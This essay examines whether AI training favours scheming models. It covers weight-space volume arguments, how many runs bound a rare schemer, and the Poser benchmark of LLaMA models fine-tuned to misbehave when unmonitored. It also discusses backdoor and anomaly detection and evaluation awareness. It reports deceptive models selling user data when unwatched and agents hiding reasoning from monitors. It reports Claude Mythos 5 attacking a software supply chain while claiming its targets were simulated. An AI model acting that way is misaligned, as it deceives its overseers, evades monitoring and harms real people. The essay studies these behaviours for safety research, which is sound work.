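This is evidence against the strong volume hypothesis. Each cluster contains several of the 100 runs, so neither can be hundreds of times more likely than the other. But the training set has about 393,000 examples, and under the free energy formula a difference of one unit in λ would multiply the odds by that number. Unless the formula's terms cancel almost exactly, a Bayesian learner would end up in the same cluster practically every time. It is more likely that early randomness determined the cluster and later training couldn't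 change it. Some of that randomness came from the new output layer, and later training of a modern language model usually doesn't add one.

Larger models aren't always more consistent across fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

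Researchers have usually done only a few runs with newer language models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning always made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, but by varying amounts. One Llama model with about a billion weights had a harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82 after fine-tuning, depending on the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also used five seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studied human-like cognitive biases, used three and noted that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

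### How many runs it takes to bound a rare outcome

A few runs can't show that an outcome is rare. If each run independently has probability p of producing a schemer, the chance that n runs produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n. So if n runs produce no schemers, we can rule out only higher values of p with 95% confidence.

| Runs, none producing a schemer | Highest probability of scheming not ruled out |
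|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of 300 runs produces a schemer, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the test for schemers detects only half of them, 300 clean results give an upper limit of 2%. The same arithmetic applies to random search. If none of 300 noisy copies talks like a pirate, copies that do could still make up as much as about 1% of the Gaussian around the checkpoint. Gröger and colleagues' search may have missed some, because it retested only the 20 copies that did best on a short first test.

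A handful of runs can refute a confident forecast of scheming, but even hundreds can't establish a confident forecast of safety. The worked example had a total of 48 nats in favour of the aligned region. A probability of 1% corresponds to log odds of 4.6 nats against, and 300 clean runs can't distinguish 48 nats from 5. Without the loss gap, the total was 52 nats in favour of deception, and one aligned result would be enough to refute that.

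### Repeating the run from different checkpoints

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models, differing only in their random seeds, to see how much the checkpoint matters. The training data contained statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but not their coordinates.

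Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines that connect cities. In every training question, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions of the same kind, median accuracy was 0.89. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, even though the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another.

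Researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. The models that clearly generalised well or badly gave similar results every time, and only borderline ones varied much. Pretraining had therefore largely determined how the models would generalise, but the pretraining loss gave little indication of how well they would do so. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best.

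Yang and Park improved two of the bad models by training their hidden states to resemble those of a good model before fine-tuning. The two models then reached accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27 on mixed questions, while ordinary fine-tuning had left both near the bottom of the range. Training a bad model to imitate the good model's outputs didn't help. A global count of solutions would include these better ones, although ordinary fine-tuning from the bad checkpoints did not reach them.

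In another version, no pretraining statement connected the two groups of cities. Yang and Park added the missing connections after pretraining and ran 25 fine-tuning runs, none of which generalised. According to the table above, this result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 11%.

Evidence of this kind about misalignment is weaker. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that begin to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But fine-tuning the same starting model on different datasets produced different patterns of misbehaviour, so the checkpoint alone doesn't determine the result.

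### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its starting model?

If reinforcement learning changes the model only slightly, the starting model is a better guide to the result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science and tool use, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from an outside source. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had changed the model's outputs on that task less, as measured by KL divergence, and had preserved more of its earlier abilities. It did so without an added penalty for moving away from the starting model.

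Reinforcement learning seems to stay closer to the starting checkpoint because it trains on the model's own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task. The two that used the model's own attempts, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, stayed closer to the start than the two that used outside answers.

They also prove that when answers are rewarded simply as right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges, under certain conditions, to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always succeed. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by method B 30% of the time, and correctly by method C 10% of the time. The closest policy that always succeeds uses B 75% of the time and C 25%, so B remains three times as common as C.

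Under this theorem, the starting model determines the relative frequency of equally rewarded behaviours after training, and the number of weight settings that could implement each behaviour doesn't matter. If the checkpoint solves a task honestly a thousand times as often as it solves it while planning to deceive its trainers, training preserves that ratio. A developer could estimate the ratio before training by sampling from the checkpoint, if the plans were visible in the output.

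But real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that any blend of two allowed policies is also allowed, which isn't generally true of a neural network of fixed size. Real runs also use a limited number of attempts, so a rare method can disappear or take over by chance. And because the theorem is about outputs, it doesn't separate an aligned model from a schemer that imitates it perfectly in training. Both have the same KL divergence from the starting model on the training tasks, so a preference for staying close to that model doesn't favor either one.

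Outputs can also stay close to the checkpoint's while the weights change a lot. In a small experiment with digit images, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total change in the weights explained 34%. The link between KL divergence and forgetting may be weaker for larger models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced smaller KL divergences, but their correlation with forgetting was only 0.52.

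Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning leaves most weights exactly as they were, which would suggest that the trained model also stays close to the original in weight space. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this result to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes. When they used 32-bit numbers, the model performed just as well, but training no longer left any weights unchanged.

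*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers better evidence of closeness in weights. It used a linear formula based on the starting weights to approximate models trained by reinforcement learning. The approximation was within 0.042 nats of the real model for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on maths, but it was much less accurate for supervised fine-tuning. When such an approximation holds throughout a run, the geometry near the checkpoint is simple, and the run is unlikely to have crossed into a distant valley.

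Most of the change from reinforcement learning may also occur in the first few words of an answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave models the same text before and after reinforcement learning and compared their next-token probabilities. The difference was largest at the start of the response and then fell sharply. Training had made certain openings more likely, but once an answer had begun, the original model would continue it much as the trained model did. This fits the idea that later training mostly selects among things the checkpoint can already do.

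These averages don't rule out a large change in rare situations. Suppose the KL divergence between a model before and after training is 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on all the others. The average is then 0.001 nats, about a fortieth of the error in the linear approximation. A schemer that waits for a rare opportunity could differ from its starting model in this way.

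## Telling deceptive from aligned solutions

To put numbers into the log odds formula, we first have to decide which weights count as aligned and which as deceptive. We can't distinguish them by training loss, because a schemer that plays along perfectly does as well on every training example as an aligned model. Scherlis and Belrose face a similar difficulty when they compare two regions that both have low training loss, and they suggest telling the regions apart by how their networks perform on held-out examples. Schemers are harder to label than networks that merely generalise badly, because a schemer may also do well on ordinary held-out examples.

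### Two classes in one region

The shape of the loss may not distinguish the classes either. In the toy case, classes A and B lie on a single line of zero-loss solutions, and nothing about the loss changes at (½, ½), where the two classes meet. Every point on the line has an LLC of ½, so an LLC estimate made in class A also holds for class B. The simplicity term is therefore zero, regardless of which class occupies more of the line.

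Solutions in one connected region can have different LLCs, as they do on the two axes for the loss w₁²w₂⁴. To detect the difference, researchers would have to keep the sampling chain close to its starting point.

Work on backdoors gives some reason to expect shared regions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a well-hidden backdoor must depend mostly on flat directions, where changing the weights hardly affects the loss on normal inputs. A backdoor that used steep directions would damage ordinary performance, so standard tests would probably catch it. They confirmed this pattern in a toy model.

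If the same is true of a schemer, researchers might be able to remove its hidden behaviour by moving along flat directions, in which case the schemer would share a low-loss region with an aligned model. But the argument covers only small changes to the trained weights, so it doesn't show that a flat path leads all the way to an aligned model. It also applies only to machinery that normal inputs don't use, and a schemer that decides in every training task whether to act aligned uses part of its scheming machinery each time.

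### Choosing the inputs that draw the boundary

If the loss doesn't separate deceptive from aligned solutions, we have to separate them by their behaviour on inputs outside training. Which inputs we choose can change the measured volumes enormously. Suppose the trainers of the toy model wanted it to return its input unchanged, which means w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. We call a solution bad if its output is off by more than 1 on a test input. As before, we draw weights from a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint (0.3, 0.1), with a standard deviation of 0.1, and keep those that fit the training example.

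If the test input is 2, the error is 2w₂, so a solution is bad when w₂ is above ½ or below −½, and 8% of the volume is bad. If the test input is 3, the error is 6w₂, and 99.95% of the volume is bad. Changing this one test input raises the log odds of a bad solution by 10 nats, even though the checkpoint, the training data and the Gaussian stay the same.

If a single failure makes a solution bad, adding test inputs can move weights from the good class to the bad one but never back. Suppose requiring good behaviour on some new inputs constrains 20 more directions, and each constraint makes the aligned region ten times narrower. The region's volume then falls by a factor of 10²⁰, or 46 nats, which would cancel nearly all of the 48 nats in favour of alignment in the worked example.

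The effect also works in reverse. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) proposes that a model evaluated on only part of its training data probably has extra flat directions, which would make its measured volume larger. In its volume experiments, EleutherAI found no significant difference between using uniformly random inputs and inputs based on the training data. But the networks were small, and the experiments didn't test for behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

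If we required good behaviour on every input, hardly any network would count as aligned, because every network makes mistakes on some inputs. The count would have the same flaw as the parody about overfitting. The test inputs therefore have to distinguish deception from ordinary error. For example, we could give the model chances to gain something by betraying its trainers and check whether it takes them more often when it expects to get away with it.

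### Whether goals have sharp edges

A schemer is supposed to differ from an aligned model in its goal, so defining the classes by behaviour may seem to leave out the difference that matters. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls the belief in such inner goals *goal realism*. It holds instead that a goal is only an observer's summary of behaviour, a view it calls *goal reductionism*.

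A puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrates the dispute. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots, because both catch the same prey. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who answered that the frog has no inner goal precise enough to distinguish flies from black dots.

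On this view, there is no sharp line between schemers and aligned models. Suppose a model sabotages its trainers' work in one situation out of 10,000 and behaves well in all the others. One observer might call it a schemer that rarely gets an opportunity, and another might call it an aligned model with a flaw. If goals are only summaries, neither description has to be the true one, and the volume of "the deceptive class" depends on which one we adopt.

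Finding an explicit objective inside a model might not show whether the model is deceptive or aligned. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it searches through enough plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a brilliant scheme for avoiding lawsuits. The objective inside the system is then a poor description of what the system does.

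Inner goals may still matter despite this example. A person who books a flight because they want to see New York has some representation of that aim, and it explains the booking. A model that planned in a similar way could have a goal that researchers might one day read from its internals. The boundary between deceptive and aligned solutions would be sharper for such models than for models that act from a bundle of habits.

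We don't need to settle this dispute to make a counting argument, because we can distinguish solutions by their later behaviour. To find out whether a frog snaps at flies or at black dots, we can throw it a black pellet. A commenter on the essay gives a similar example from machine learning. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right, and kept going right when the coin was elsewhere. People could see this problem, and fix it by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, without deciding what the agent "really" wanted.

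Belrose and Pope accept in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change without changing its behaviour in some possible scenario. Reductionism therefore threatens the counting argument less than it first seems to, since people worried about scheming are worried about what the model will do. But that scenario may be one that no tester thinks of. Reductionism also doesn't settle how often a model must defect to count as a schemer, so measuring how much volume belongs to models that defect in at least 0.01%, 1% or 10% of a fixed set of situations would be more informative than giving one figure for "schemers".

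### One schemer is not the whole class

With a boundary and an example on each side, researchers can compare the two examples. But the weight of the deceptive class is the sum over every deceptive region the run could reach, and nobody has seen most of those regions. In the worked example, all K regions had the same size, which avoided this problem because K then mattered only through its logarithm.

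Real regions could differ greatly in size. Suppose there are a million deceptive regions whose log volumes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 nats. The largest will typically be about 97 nats above the average log volume and account for most of the total volume. Someone who measured a region of average log volume and added the usual 14 nats for a million regions would underestimate the class's log volume by about 83 nats, more than enough to reverse the conclusion of the worked example.

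If the volume hypothesis were true and ordinary training had produced the example, the example would probably come from one of the largest regions, because training would reach those most often. We can't assume this about a model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive. They chose the data to produce deception, so training may have reached a region that ordinary training would never reach.

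### A benchmark of known deceivers

Deliberate training at least provides reliable labels. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. Each copy trained on about 1,200 role-play scenarios with a choice between two actions. Half of the copies learned to behave well in every scenario, for instance by always telling the truth. The others learned to maximise money, reward or their own survival, but only when they were unlikely to get caught. In one scenario, a smart-home system can sell its users' data. The money maximiser learned to sell only if the company doesn't monitor data access carefully.

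Pairing each of the 18 aligned models with each of the 18 deceptive ones gives 324 pairs. The challenge is to identify the deceptive model in each pair using only prompts to which both models give the same answer. The best method added random noise to the models' activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. As the noise increased, the deceptive models chose misaligned answers more often, while the aligned ones changed relatively little. The method identified the deceptive model in 98% of pairs, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only the two models' confidence.

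Clymer and colleagues discovered this method partly by accident. They tried to make the models believe that misbehaving was safe, by adding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent that belief. Adding the direction identified every deceptive model, but subtracting it worked equally well, so the direction probably had nothing to do with the belief. They say it is unclear why their successful methods work or whether those methods would catch more sophisticated deceivers.

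They also found evidence that deceptive and aligned models can share a low-loss region. They fine-tuned the deceptive models on the models' own answers, hoping to remove any computation those answers didn't need. The training loss stayed near zero, so it put almost no pressure on the models to change. But after 100 steps, they gave the aligned action an average probability of 76% in scenarios where they had previously given it almost none.

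This result is encouraging because it resembles the case in which both solutions fit the data equally well. But these models learned to deceive in a short fine-tuning run, and more training may have weakened a recent, narrow habit. A schemer that used its long-term goal to decide how to act in every training task might not lose that goal so easily.

### Testing volume as a lie detector

EleutherAI used this benchmark to test whether local volume could reveal misalignment. Scherlis and Belrose had hoped that local volume might help detect scheming, and had speculated that measuring it on a narrow set of problems could indicate how hard a model is "thinking" about them. EleutherAI hypothesised that small changes to the weights would alter behaviour more in a model engaged in deep strategising, so a misaligned model should have a smaller local volume than an aligned one.

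The team compared the truth-telling and instruction-following models with the deceptive maximisers. They used Scherlis and Belrose's estimator with 25 random directions and a KL cutoff such as 0.01 nats.

The result went slightly against the hypothesis. With weight noise, the misaligned models changed a little less on average than the aligned ones, and the measurement separated the two groups poorly however the team interpreted it. Activation noise still worked, as in the original benchmark. EleutherAI was surprised, so it tried measuring both methods by KL divergence and limiting the weight noise to the layer where it had added the activation noise. The two methods still gave very different results.

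The strength of the noise may explain part of this. The misaligned models stood out only under strong activation noise, whereas local volume depends on how far the weights can move before the outputs change slightly. A model could be stable under small disturbances and still stop appearing aligned sooner under large ones.

The slightly lower sensitivity of the misaligned models is unreliable evidence for the counting argument. Lower sensitivity would give them larger volumes, but we can't infer how much larger from a small difference in sensitivity. In a model with 13 billion weights, a region only 0.001% wider in every direction has a log volume 130,000 nats larger. The estimator's error could easily be greater than that, so even the sign of the difference is unreliable.

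The benchmark also doesn't quite make the comparison the argument needs, which is between deceptive and aligned models that fit the same training data. Its deceptive models were trained to misbehave when nobody was watching, and its aligned models were trained not to, so neither kind fits the other's data.

### Volumes for single inputs

EleutherAI also tried to use volume to detect individual inputs that a model processes abnormally, such as inputs that trigger a backdoor. It calculated a local volume for each input, based on how far the weights could move before the model's output on that input changed. AUROC measures how well a detector does this, as the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

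| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Treat a small volume as suspicious | 0.380 |
| Compare distances in fixed random directions with those for trusted inputs | 0.572 |
| Look for outliers in the activations | 0.762 |

The first method did worse than guessing, which means the anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes than the normal ones. Reversing the ranking would raise its score only to 0.620. Its average covers eight datasets and those of the other two methods cover ten, but the gap in scores is too large for that to matter much.

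These results made EleutherAI more pessimistic about using local volume to detect misalignment. Local volume had also failed earlier to predict which networks learn, and for both reasons the team stopped planning further work in this direction. The team argues that weights are a complex compression of the training data, with no meaning that people can interpret, and that it makes more sense to study how a model's behaviour depends on the data.

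Keenan and colleagues have since shown that sampling around a model's weights can detect anomalies well if one measures the correlation between losses instead of volume. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and record the model's loss on a few trusted examples and on the input they want to check. The two losses tend to rise and fall together across the samples if the model processes that input normally, but are much less correlated if a backdoor produces the output.

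To see why, suppose the trusted examples depend only on a steep direction in weight space and a backdoor depends only on a flat one. The trusted loss keeps the sampled weights close to the original weights in the steep direction but lets them move freely in the flat direction. The loss on an input with the trigger then varies a great deal, independently of the loss on the trusted examples. This method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor in language models.

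EleutherAI's negative results are therefore good evidence that a single volume figure can't identify the kinds of misaligned model or input it tested, but they don't rule out useful information in the area around a trained model. The correlation method also needs an input that activates the hidden behaviour, so it can't label a model if nobody has found the trigger.

These results don't refute the counting argument either, because the argument is about the total volume of each class. If Bob finds that Chinese and Mexican restaurants have similar floor areas, he can't use floor area to tell them apart, but he still doesn't know which kind takes up more of the city. They also don't test whether training favours larger regions. The results do remove one hope for solving the labelling problem, which was that researchers could recognise deceptive solutions by their distinctive volumes, without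 seeing them misbehave.

### When the model suspects a test

That leaves behaviour as the most direct way to label an ordinary model. Developers can put it in situations where a schemer would have a reason to defect. Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen (2026), in *Propensities Please*, go further and fine-tune the model on synthetic documents to convince it that there is no effective oversight. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the label applies to a slightly different model from the one whose volume a researcher wants to measure.

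Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment if the model suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

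Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model is a schemer, and that a schemer would recognise 96% of tests and behave well in them, but would misbehave in the rest. Passing one test lowers the probability only to 9.6%. Passing a hundred lowers it to about 0.2% if the schemer recognises each test independently of the others. But if all the tests share a feature that gives them away, such as an implausible company name, passing all hundred may lower the probability little more than passing one.

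A model might consider whether a situation is a test without believing that it is, or believe it without acting differently. Anthropic tried to connect awareness to behaviour by using interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

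*Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026) disputes the premise that current models are very good at recognising tests, and argues that people mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness. This matters because a schemer has to tell tests from real opportunities to defect. If it suspects a test 96% of the time in real use as well, its suspicion doesn't help it choose when to defect, and its behaviour in tests may be fairly representative of its behaviour in real use.

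Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence of misalignment than good behaviour is of alignment. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain by targeting real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

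XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models recognised the evaluation. If they did recognise it, their good behaviour doesn't tell us whether to count them as aligned.
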